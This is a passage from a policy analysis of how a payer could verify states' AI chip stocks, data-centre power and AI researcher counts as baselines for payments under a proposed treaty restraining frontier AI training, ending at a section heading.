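Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by count but only about 10% of the computing performance, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

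Operations per second leave out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that includes both and compares how well hardware runs finished models. Each state will prefer conversion ratios that favor its own chips, so the payer should fix the ratios before any state declares anything. The ratios should be based on training performance, because the agreement restrains training.

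### Customs statistics

Customs offices record goods by code, and no code covers AI chips alone. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one code for processors and another for servers and similar machines. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the first and $35 billion under the second. But World Trade Atlas, a trade data website, cautions that these codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

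Chip import statistics can greatly understate how many chips a country receives. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States would need to import about 15% of the world's chips on net to meet its needs. In 2023 it reported $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. Many of the rest presumably arrived inside servers, phones and cars, which are recorded under separate trade codes. A payer that relied only on the chip import figure would credit the United States with 3% of the chips, though it holds nearly three-quarters of AI compute.

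Customs data are more useful when combined with knowledge of the industry. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan near the end of production, so Epoch can track shipments from there and add an estimate of the chips China makes for itself. These data are the source of the 72% figure for the United States, and they put China's share at about 10%. The American share has been rising and reached 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

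Re-exports cause further errors. If a server company brings 10,000 accelerators into Malaysia, assembles them into servers and ships them to Indonesia, both countries record 10,000 imports. Subtracting exports from imports corrects this double count only if the exporting country records what leaves. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

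A payer relying on Malaysia's own trade records would credit Malaysia with $3.2 billion of servers that China reports receiving. If these were all H100 servers, at roughly $35,000 per chip, they would contain about 90,000 accelerators. The true number is surely lower, since servers come in many kinds, but the payer should always compare a state's export records with its partners' import records.

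The revenue by country that chipmakers publish in their accounts may be based on the invoice address rather than where the chips are delivered. If a multinational buys 10,000 chips through its Singapore office for a data centre in Thailand, the purchase can count towards the maker's Singapore sales even though no chips enter Singapore. Only a delivery record for the final site can confirm where the chips went.

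Smuggled chips don't appear in the official records of the country where they end up. Epoch estimates that they made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, with a wide range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A payer would also have to decide whether smuggled chips should count toward payments.

### Export licences and registers

An export licence shows the most a seller was allowed to ship. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that one American licensing rule could let sellers export up to a million chips to China, mostly Nvidia's H200. Far fewer seem to have reached the mainland. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

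How the stockpile counts also depends on whether the agreement treats Hong Kong and mainland China as one customs territory. United Nations trade data treat them as separate. If the agreement did the same, China could add 600,000 chips to its baseline by approving a delivery between the two. If it treated them as one territory, those chips would already count, although none is running.

Licences also provide little information about what happens to chips later. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says the US licensing office has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export. The think tank CNAS (2025) has proposed that companies notify the office of every export, re-export and change of owner. Importing countries could also keep records. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia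 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received.

A chip register would bring these records together. MIRI's draft requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare them to national authorities. For a restraint payment, each entry would need at least the chip's serial number, model, owner and site, and the date somebody last saw it working. No country seems to run such a register yet.

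A payment might make it easier to build a list of a country's chips. Under a plain ban, an owner who declares chips gets mainly inspections and restrictions in return. If declared chips earn money, the government has a reason to find and list every cluster in the country, including those that outsiders have missed. The list would probably be more complete than under a ban, but it would also contain more entries that do not belong there.

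### Public lists of clusters

The same incentive could help with public datasets, whose main fault is that they are incomplete. Epoch AI records each computing cluster's country, owner, users and number of chips, along with a certainty rating. In May 2025, it put about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China.

The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data to compare countries and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch's separate list of large AI data centres covers less than half of the world's estimated compute. Neither list could serve as a baseline, but both are good for checking one. If a state declares a cluster of 100,000 chips that no analyst has noticed, inspectors should go there first.

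Counting buildings would be far worse, because data centres differ so much in size. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, but that total is a poor measure of its AI capacity. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, yet a tally of buildings would count the two equally.

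### Location checks

Sales, customs and licence records describe a chip's past, while a location check shows where it is now. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed five kinds of check: in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and geolocation based on signal timing met all four criteria.

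In the timing method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds came from a chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. Congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. This suits a restraint payment because the state wants to prove that a chip is inside its borders, and a fast reply to a server in the middle of the country is good evidence of that.

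Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing-based location checks in any of the more than 10 million scenarios that Feldgoise and colleagues simulated. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also describes timing as the most promising approach. It could run as software at fairly low cost, and would work better alongside a central register. Avellar's later report for the same institute, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, covers only methods that governments could introduce within about a year. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the proposed US Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, and these might include regular location checks.

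A critic of the bill in Tech Policy Press is much less confident, arguing that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. The critic also points out that a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way. Periodic checks avoid some of the first objection, since the payer only needs to know where a chip is a few times a year. The second objection is correct, and is another reason for choosing a rule based mainly on location.

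Scher and colleagues expect tracking through chip software to work against private smugglers but not against a determined state, and here a state is making the claim. They add that current chips lack the feature and that owners could decline the update. A payer has some leverage over updates because it can refuse to pay for any chip that does not respond to the tracking software.

### What works at each size of cluster

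Scher and colleagues rated eleven methods for finding chips in clusters of different sizes. The ratings below are for foreign inspectors checking on a government. "Strong" means very useful, and "partial" means somewhat useful but not reliable. The columns give cluster size in H100-equivalents.

| | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for registration | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 | Never |
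| Mandatory reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |
| Supply-chain tracking | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |
| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Strong | Partial | – | – | – |
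| Power monitoring | Strong | Strong | – | – | – | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
| Storage and compensation schemes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
| Tracking through chip software | – | – | – | Partial | Partial | – |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A government looking for chips at home can interview data-centre staff more freely than foreigners can, so interviews are a strong method for detecting as few as 100 chips. It can also run sting operations against small unregistered clusters. Whistleblowers are only a partial help to it and matter more to foreigners, who have fewer ways to find out about a secret state project.

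These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested most of the methods on AI chips. The general pattern is still plausible, because large clusters need big buildings, a lot of power and many staff, while 16 chips fit in a couple of servers. Small clusters also matter less to the total chip count. MIRI's timetable assumes that most chips are in relatively few places, based on a distribution of cluster sizes fitted to data from Pilz and colleagues. On that assumption, inspectors would register most chips quickly, although most clusters would take much longer.

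A payer could save two years by leaving out every cluster below 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the loss in accuracy would be small for any state near the frontier. States would respond by merging small clusters into larger ones to qualify. Large clusters are easier to monitor, which is why MIRI wants to consolidate chips, but they are also more useful for training.

The table would look different if its purpose were to catch exaggeration. Mandatory reporting works well against owners who might otherwise stay silent, but it can't verify a claim for payment, because the claim is itself a report. Satellites can show that a hall exists and gives off heat, but not whether it holds 15,000 chips or 20,000. Supply-chain tracking would still be useful, because a state that declares 20,000 chips should be able to show where it got them.

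### Chips that are broken, borrowed or counted twice

If a register gives each chip a serial number, inspectors can check for exaggeration by picking a few chips at random and seeing whether they work. In the earlier example, state B had 5,000 working accelerators and declared 20,000, so three-quarters of its entries were false. If inspectors test just three, the chance that all three pass is 0.25³, or less than 2%. If only a tenth of the entries were false, inspectors running 30 tests would miss the fraud about 4% of the time. If a hundredth were false, they would need about 300 tests for similar confidence, and a fraud that small may not be worth the trouble of catching.

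Inspectors cannot tell whether a chip works just by looking at it, so they would have to give it a calculation with a known answer and time the result. This would also confirm that the chip is the model on the label. The site's power use is a useful cross-check. If a whole inventory may have been staged for the visit, inspectors should choose the sites and chips themselves at short notice.

MIRI's inspection rules would be too weak for verifying the chip counts that payments depend on. They allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, each one needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, and the host has 24 hours to open the site. Those limits protect a state from harassment by its rivals, but when a state is asking for money, the payer can make routine access a condition of payment.

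Borrowed chips are harder to detect because they are real, working and where the state says they are, but they are returned after the count. Repeated location checks would show which chips had stayed, and averaging the baseline over a year would make borrowing expensive. If inspectors count the chips in every member state on the same day, a chip that one member has lent to another will be missing from the lender's total. This would not reveal a loan from a country outside the agreement, but a record of ownership transfers, such as the one CNAS proposed, might.

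Double counting is mostly a bookkeeping problem. It can happen without any intent to deceive, when a cloud company and its customer both declare the same machines or when a cluster moves during the count. A single international register would reject any serial number already entered. With separate national registers, someone would have to compare them, and governments may be reluctant to share the locations of all their chips.

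Adding up all the states' claims provides another check, since states cannot together own more chips than the makers have sold. This check is currently imprecise. A 15% error, like the one in Epoch's Blackwell estimate, would amount to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if it applied to the world total, which is more than China's entire stock of about 2 million by Epoch's figures. The makers' own records would make the check much more precise, but it would still not account for chips that have worn out.

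### What the chips are used for

How the state uses its chips does not matter for the baseline, but after the base date the payer needs to know whether it is using them to serve customers or to do forbidden research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for telling these uses apart. It covers companies that agree to spend less of their compute on making AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and, depending on the kind of job, the person responsible, the model and the data. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. A job that advances capabilities and also serves another purpose would count as advancing them.

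The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to screening for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% both serves customers and produces training data. The disclosure would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from those classed as harmless, so that readers can judge the classification.

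Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is an estimate, and no auditor has yet tried the system on a company that was trying to fool it.

Even 6% is a lot if the goal is to prevent a single large training run. In a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6% would be 6,000. By MIRI's figures, that many chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about two days. An audit of this quality could show that a country had moved most of its compute away from frontier research, but it could not rule out that the country had trained one forbidden model.

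The scheme also relies on penalties that work better against companies than against states. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial reports, so that executives have a personal reason to check them. But a government that has decided to break the agreement will not prosecute its own developers for helping. The payer would need foreign auditors with direct access to the logs, and would have to be able to stop the payments.

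Computing capacity outside the audited company is one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most. A state could use the same loophole by renting chips abroad. Its domestic logs could be accurate while its researchers trained a frontier model in a foreign data centre. The auditors would therefore need customer records from cloud companies in other countries, including countries that receive no payment and have little reason to cooperate.

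## Measuring data-centre power

Electricity use is harder to fake than customer records or job logs, because accelerators cannot run without power and turn nearly all of it into heat. A large AI data centre therefore needs a substation, backup generators and rows of cooling equipment, most of which stand outdoors where satellites can photograph them. Power figures can show whether a site could run all the chips a state claims, but they are a poor substitute for counting the chips, because the same number of megawatts can support very different amounts of compute.

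### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centres, supplies most of the numbers for the conversion. Suppose a site can draw 100 MW. To account for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, Epoch divides this by 1.2 for sites run by the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. Dividing by 1.2 leaves 83.3 MW for computing equipment, called the site's IT power. Epoch then divides by 1.14 to account for equipment outside the AI servers, which leaves 73.1 MW for the servers themselves.

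Each accelerator also shares its server with ordinary processors, memory and networking hardware. An H100 draws 700 watts, but Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws up to 1,200 watts alone and about 1,830 watts with its share of the server's other hardware. The B200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

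| | Filled with H100s | Filled with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Computing equipment (÷ 1.2) | 83.3 MW | 83.3 MW |
| AI servers (÷ 1.14) | 73.1 MW | 73.1 MW |
| Server power per chip | 1,275 W | 1,830 W |
| Number of chips | 57,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 57,000 | 101,000 |

The B200 site has fewer chips but about three-quarters more compute. If less efficient cooling raised the first divisor to 1.4, the H100 site would hold only 49,000 chips.

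The gap will widen as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is more than four times the compute on two-thirds more power. At the 2028 ratio, the 100 MW site in the table would hold about 191,000 H100-equivalents, over three times as many as with H100s.

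Ranking data centres by power can put them in the wrong order for computing capacity. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any that Epoch AI knows of, at 1,037 MW, and has 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents with only 946 MW.

Epoch often does not know which chips a site contains. It infers them from who owns the site, assuming that a company installs chips about three months after buying them. That works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases analysts follow closely. A payer would have little evidence of which chips were in a government site using smuggled or domestic ones unless it inspected the servers.

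### Satellites, heat and permits

Epoch finds many sites through news reports, then looks for cooling units, generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The cooling equipment is the best clue to size. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these details, and a permit listing the water flow through the towers implied almost exactly the same figure.

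Most estimates are less precise. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true figure could easily be 71 or 140 MW. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a far bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one such data centre can house tens of thousands of chips.

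This is still good enough to catch a large exaggeration. In the earlier example, state B had 5,000 working accelerators and declared 20,000. If the chips are H100s, 20,000 would need about 35 MW at the site and 5,000 would need about 9 MW, so even a poor estimate would reveal the difference. But if B had 17,000 chips and declared 20,000, the power estimate would be consistent with both numbers.

Cooling equipment shows what a site could support, but not whether it is operating. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to help establish when a data centre starts operating. A payer would need the host's permission to fly a drone, but a state asking for money has a reason to give it.

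Air quality permits provide a separate estimate of a site's power. American data centres normally need one because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and their capacity. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often much lower. Epoch compared six estimates from different sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

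Few countries offer this much evidence. Permits are often unavailable online, and practice varies even between American local governments. Epoch AI's public database, now called the AI data centers hub, launched with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now covers 96 sites, still mostly American, with an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. The uncertainty range is 30% to 79% because it is hard to estimate what is missing. Sites below 100 MW are the most likely to be missed.

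Analysts also disagree. Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranks New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while the consultancy SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch publishes its method but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, does not explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images. With billions of dollars at stake, states would want a written procedure that their own analysts could repeat.

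### Grid records and official surveys

Meters are far more accurate than satellite estimates, and utilities already have them at every large site, but getting the data is difficult. American regulators have approved a plan for utilities to report customers of 50 MW and above to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A 50 MW site could hold about 29,000 H100s, so the register would include the biggest clusters but miss many smaller ones that a payer cares about.

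On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey that would go much further. It would cover every American data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, enough for about 700 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027. The EIA says no existing source comprehensively measures how much energy data centres use.

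The proposal followed three pilot surveys that the EIA (2026) launched in March, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies and asked each to report voluntarily on at least one data centre. The EIA told two senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), but the November notice does not say whether companies will have to answer. If they do have to, they may resist. In 2024 the EIA halted a survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

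Even with full participation, the EIA would publish only totals and keep each site's figures confidential, so a payer could check whether the national claim was plausible but could not tell which data centre had exaggerated. The United States could agree to share the confidential figures with inspectors, though it would probably need to change the rules under which it collected them.

Since 2024, the European Union has required operators to report on data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, with disappointing results. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) reported in the first round. The reporting rate was 73% in Germany and 15% in Ireland, and six countries supplied no usable data.

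The true compliance rate is unknown because only 608 of the 770 were above the 500 kW threshold, and nobody knows how many of the EU's other data centres are. If all 2,199 were above it, the rate would be 28%. Many are probably smaller, so the real rate is likely to be higher.

Some of the reported numbers are also hard to believe. The average data centre had 17.1 MW of installed IT power and used 15.5 GWh a year for its IT equipment, which would mean running at about 10% of capacity. The medians imply a more plausible 48%. A few operators may have entered capacity in the wrong units, a possibility the Commission's report also raises for other parts of the data. The gaps were even larger in the next round in the Netherlands, where Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that 27% of the reporting facilities, with 48% of the floor space, omitted their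 energy use.

More than half of the data centres that reported to the EU rent space to other companies, so the operator may not know what the tenants' machines can do. Uptime Institute recommends that whoever runs the equipment should report its capacity directly. A restraint payment would need the same rule, since the tenants know which accelerators they have.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the best-known global figures. The European Commission cites the IEA's projection that data centres will use 945 TWh a year by 2030, equivalent to a constant 108 GW. But this projection comes from a model and covers data centres of every kind, so ordinary computing can hide changes in AI computing. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports growth far below the 3.3-fold annual rise in AI compute estimated by Stanford's AI Index. A payer who relied on total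 data-centre electricity would miss most of the growth in AI compute.

### Ordinary loads, idle capacity and private power plants

Data centres that host websites, store photographs or mine cryptocurrency also need power and cooling. If ordinary cloud servers used half of the 100 MW site's power, the site could power about 29,000 H100s, but its substation would look the same. Owners can replace old servers with accelerators later, although denser racks may need new cooling first. It would be reasonable to count only the power used by AI servers, but inspectors would have to determine how much that is.

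A data centre's power capacity also differs from its consumption. Epoch says AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because chips sit idle or need maintenance. If a meter shows average consumption of 70 MW, the site's capacity could be from 88 to 117 MW. Peak readings over several months would narrow that range.

Some sites generate their own electricity, often with gas turbines, so the grid operator's records may show only a fraction of what they use. Epoch estimated 691 MW for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio using turbine permits, land-use maps and images of the cooling equipment, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. On-site generation is a minor problem on the base date, because a state seeking money will be willing to show inspectors its turbines. It becomes a serious problem afterwards, when the state might build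 a hidden site with no grid connection.

A state could cheaply imitate a working data centre by filling a hall with electric heaters, which would register on the meter and look convincing on a thermal camera. At about $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, the estimated price for data centres in Abu Dhabi, running 100 MW of heaters for a month would cost $5 million. Filling the same site with working servers and networks would cost about $2.2 billion by Epoch's cost model. Power readings therefore need to be combined with the chip tests described earlier.

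### Announced and operating capacity

Announced data-centre capacity can far exceed working capacity, as in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2025 the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. البيان (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reported in November 2026 that the country's data centres had a total of 475.8 MW in operation and another 416.5 MW under construction. The campus would have more than ten times that operating capacity, which includes ordinary cloud computing.

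The first phase of the campus is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 MW were due to start operating in the last quarter of 2026, with a target of 250 MW more each quarter after that. Even at that pace, reaching 5 GW would take nearly five more years. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, so it may need large new power plants.

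Officials are now likely to spread the project across several locations after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

At the B200 conversion rate above, 5 GW would power about 5 million H100-equivalents, or two and a half times Epoch's estimate of China's entire stock. The first 200 MW, the part closest to completion, would power about 200,000. A payer who accepted the announcement as a baseline would credit the UAE with 25 times as much compute as that first part would provide.

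The gap between planned and operating capacity is even wider in Australia. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Australia was planning a gigawatt-scale project but had no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation. It also estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle.

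Projects can stall closer to completion, too. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. American utilities receive so many speculative requests for power that they have begun to set special terms for large customers (Martucci, 2026, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*). The US energy department has also argued for tracking whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the right customers are charged for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). For a restraint payment, the same records would show how often a grid request turns into a working data centre.

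### Which stage to count

Whatever the rule, some projects will be half-finished on the base date, a problem that negotiators of naval treaties also faced with warships. Satellites can track most of the construction, including when builders clear the land, put on the roof and install the cooling equipment. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

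A finished building is a poor basis for payment. In Epoch's cost model, land, buildings and utility works make up about a third of the cost of an AI data centre, and servers and networks make up the rest. A state paid per megawatt of finished building could therefore collect the full payment for about a third of the cost of a complete data centre, without owning any accelerators.

An empty hall with a working power supply has some value, because it would save time if the state later obtained chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. If a finished hall saves between one and 3.6 years, it might be worth very roughly 5–18% as much as a full site. The estimate concerns commercial returns, and time could matter more to a state racing to reach the AI frontier.

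One cautious rule, again an illustration, would look like this:

| Stage on the base date | Main evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Public statements | None |
| Permit or grid contract | Official records | None alone, but it can limit the credit for ordered chips |
| Under construction | Satellite images | None |
| Powered hall without chips | Meter and site visit | At most 10% of a full site |
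| Chips running for several months | Meter and chip tests | Full |

At 10%, a state that built an empty hall would earn about a third as much per dollar as one that built a complete site. A payer worried about encouraging construction could safely pay nothing for empty halls, though this would treat some nearly finished programmes unfairly.

For a completed site, the payer should count the chips and, as with signed orders, use the power supply as an upper limit. The payer should not pay extra for spare power capacity, because a separate payment for megawatts would pay for the same site twice. Requiring several months of readings would also make the heater trick more expensive, though running 100 MW of heaters for a year would still cost only about $61 million.

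## Counting AI researchers

A state with chips and electricity still needs people who can train a frontier model, and these people are harder to count than chips or electricity. Inspectors can check a chip by giving it a calculation with a known answer, but they have no similar test for researchers. A government's count of its "AI workers" may include many people who have never trained a model.

### Who should count

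The count should cover people a state could put to work on a frontier training run. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to this kind of research. The notes to their draft treaty give estimates for narrower and wider groups.

David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave the narrowest estimate in a 2025 interview, saying that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. The earlier figure of about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies starts from the contributors credited on GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Those lists add up to 2,708 names, and Scher and colleagues raise the total to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.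 Millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge, including the 4.8 million who have taken Andrew Ng's machine learning course.

A country's share of the world's talent depends heavily on which group the payer counts. A country with 50 of the 5,000 technical staff has a 1% share, but if ten of those 50 are among Luan's 150, its share of that smaller group is nearly 7%.

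Contributor lists probably come closest to naming the right people. The three Chinese models account for 544 of the 2,708 names, or 20%. But Gemini 1.5's list has 1,135 names and GPT-5's only 470, a difference that may reflect how generously each company gives credit more than the size of its team. The lists would surely get longer if each added name increased the payment.

### The UAE's 120,000

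National figures can be far larger than these worldwide estimates. *Beyond Techwashing* (Al Khatib, 2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that 120,000 people in the UAE were working "in AI or related areas" in September 2023, up from 30,000 two years before. The 2023 figure is 24 times the estimated technical staff of all the top AI companies. Ten months later, *Local talent vital for UAE to achieve AI ambitions* (Gibbon, 2024) called all 120,000 "AI workers", omitting the "related areas". It also reports that more than two-thirds of companies in the UAE were struggling to fill AI-related roles.

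Neither account defines "related areas", but the starting figure suggests who may be included. Khaleej Times' *UAE on its way to becoming global AI leader* quotes the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, as saying that a survey with LinkedIn had found over 30,000 "programming-related experts". Computer Weekly gives 30,000 as the number of coders before a campaign to reach 100,000. GITEX, a Dubai technology fair, cites a LinkedIn figure of 63,000 "digital skilled professionals" during the same campaign. If these numbers belong to one series, the 120,000 are probably mostly programmers and other digital workers, though the government does not seem to have published a definition that would confirm this.

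A narrower definition gives a much lower count. An International Finance Forum index puts the world's AI talent at about 3 million people and the UAE's share at 0.7% (Ibrahim, 2025, *UAE ranks first for AI talent density in Middle East*). That share is about 21,000 people. About a third of the world total work in technical research and development, so if the UAE is typical, it has around 7,000 of them. Even this definition is loose, because nearly a million technical experts worldwide meet it, about 200 times the staff of the top companies.

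Governments can also raise the count through training. In May 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a plan to turn more than 80,000 federal employees into "Agentic AI experts", according to *Tomorrow talent*, sponsor content on CNN. Computer Weekly's *Dubai rolls out AI training for 50,000 government staff* describes a separate programme. The training may well improve public services, and it is unrelated to restraint payments. But a baseline that counted certified experts would credit the UAE with 80,000 more people, few of whom could help to train a frontier model.

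### What each kind of record misses

Conference papers show who has done publishable research and where they said they worked, so counts based on them favour academics. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely on trade secrets and avoid revealing crucial technical information. A professor who joins one of these developers may therefore stop appearing in conference papers just as they become more useful to a frontier project.

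Paper counts can also rise very fast. *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices* (2024) examines universities with suspicious publishing patterns. Lebanese American University published 21 computer science articles in 2019 and 289 in 2023, and rose from 1,053rd in the world to 57th. Rapid growth alone doesn't prove cheating, but a payer who measured talent by papers would have credited the university with almost 14 times as much talent in 2023 as in 2019.

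Citation databases identify influential researchers, but only from past work. The best-known list, data company Clarivate's Highly Cited Researchers, used papers published from 2014 to 2024 for its 2025 edition. It also covers every field of science. In the 2026 edition, the United States has 37% of the entries and mainland China 21%, as 王 and 宛 (2026) report in *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单*. The International Finance Forum's index gives them similar shares of AI talent, about a third and 24%. The shares may be similar simply because both countries do a great deal of science.

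The newest talent trackers use LinkedIn profiles. Stanford's 2026 AI Index ranks the UAE second in the world, after Luxembourg, for net migration of AI professionals in 2025. The UAE had a net gain of 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, against 1.22 in the United States, according to The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026). The UAE also ranked first for growth in AI talent concentration, which rose 121% between 2019 and 2025, according to Gulf News' *UAE records world's highest increase in AI talent concentration over six years*.

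Both are rates, but a frontier project needs a certain number of people. A country with 5 million LinkedIn members gains 2,200 professionals at a rate of 4.4 per 10,000, while a country with 200 million members gains 24,400 at a rate of 1.22. Members also write their own profiles, and LinkedIn's coverage is poor in China, where it closed its last local service in 2023.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer UAE Analysis* (2026) draws on more than 840 million job advertisements from 24 countries. But advertisements count vacancies rather than employed researchers, and a state could post more of them at almost no cost.

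Payroll records are the best evidence of who employs somebody, but they do not show what the person can do, and the state seeking payment controls them. Visa records cover only foreigners. They would include most of the workforce in the UAE, which has about 1.3 million citizens and 10 million foreigners according to Semafor, but would miss nearly every researcher in China.

A payer would probably have to combine these sources. Papers and contributor lists could supply names, payroll and travel records could confirm where each person works, and interviews could establish what they have done. MIRI's draft provides for interviews with researchers and monitoring of their employment to enforce its ban on some kinds of research. Such checks are practical for several thousand people worldwide but would be unworkable for 120,000 in one country.

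### Birthplace, training or employer

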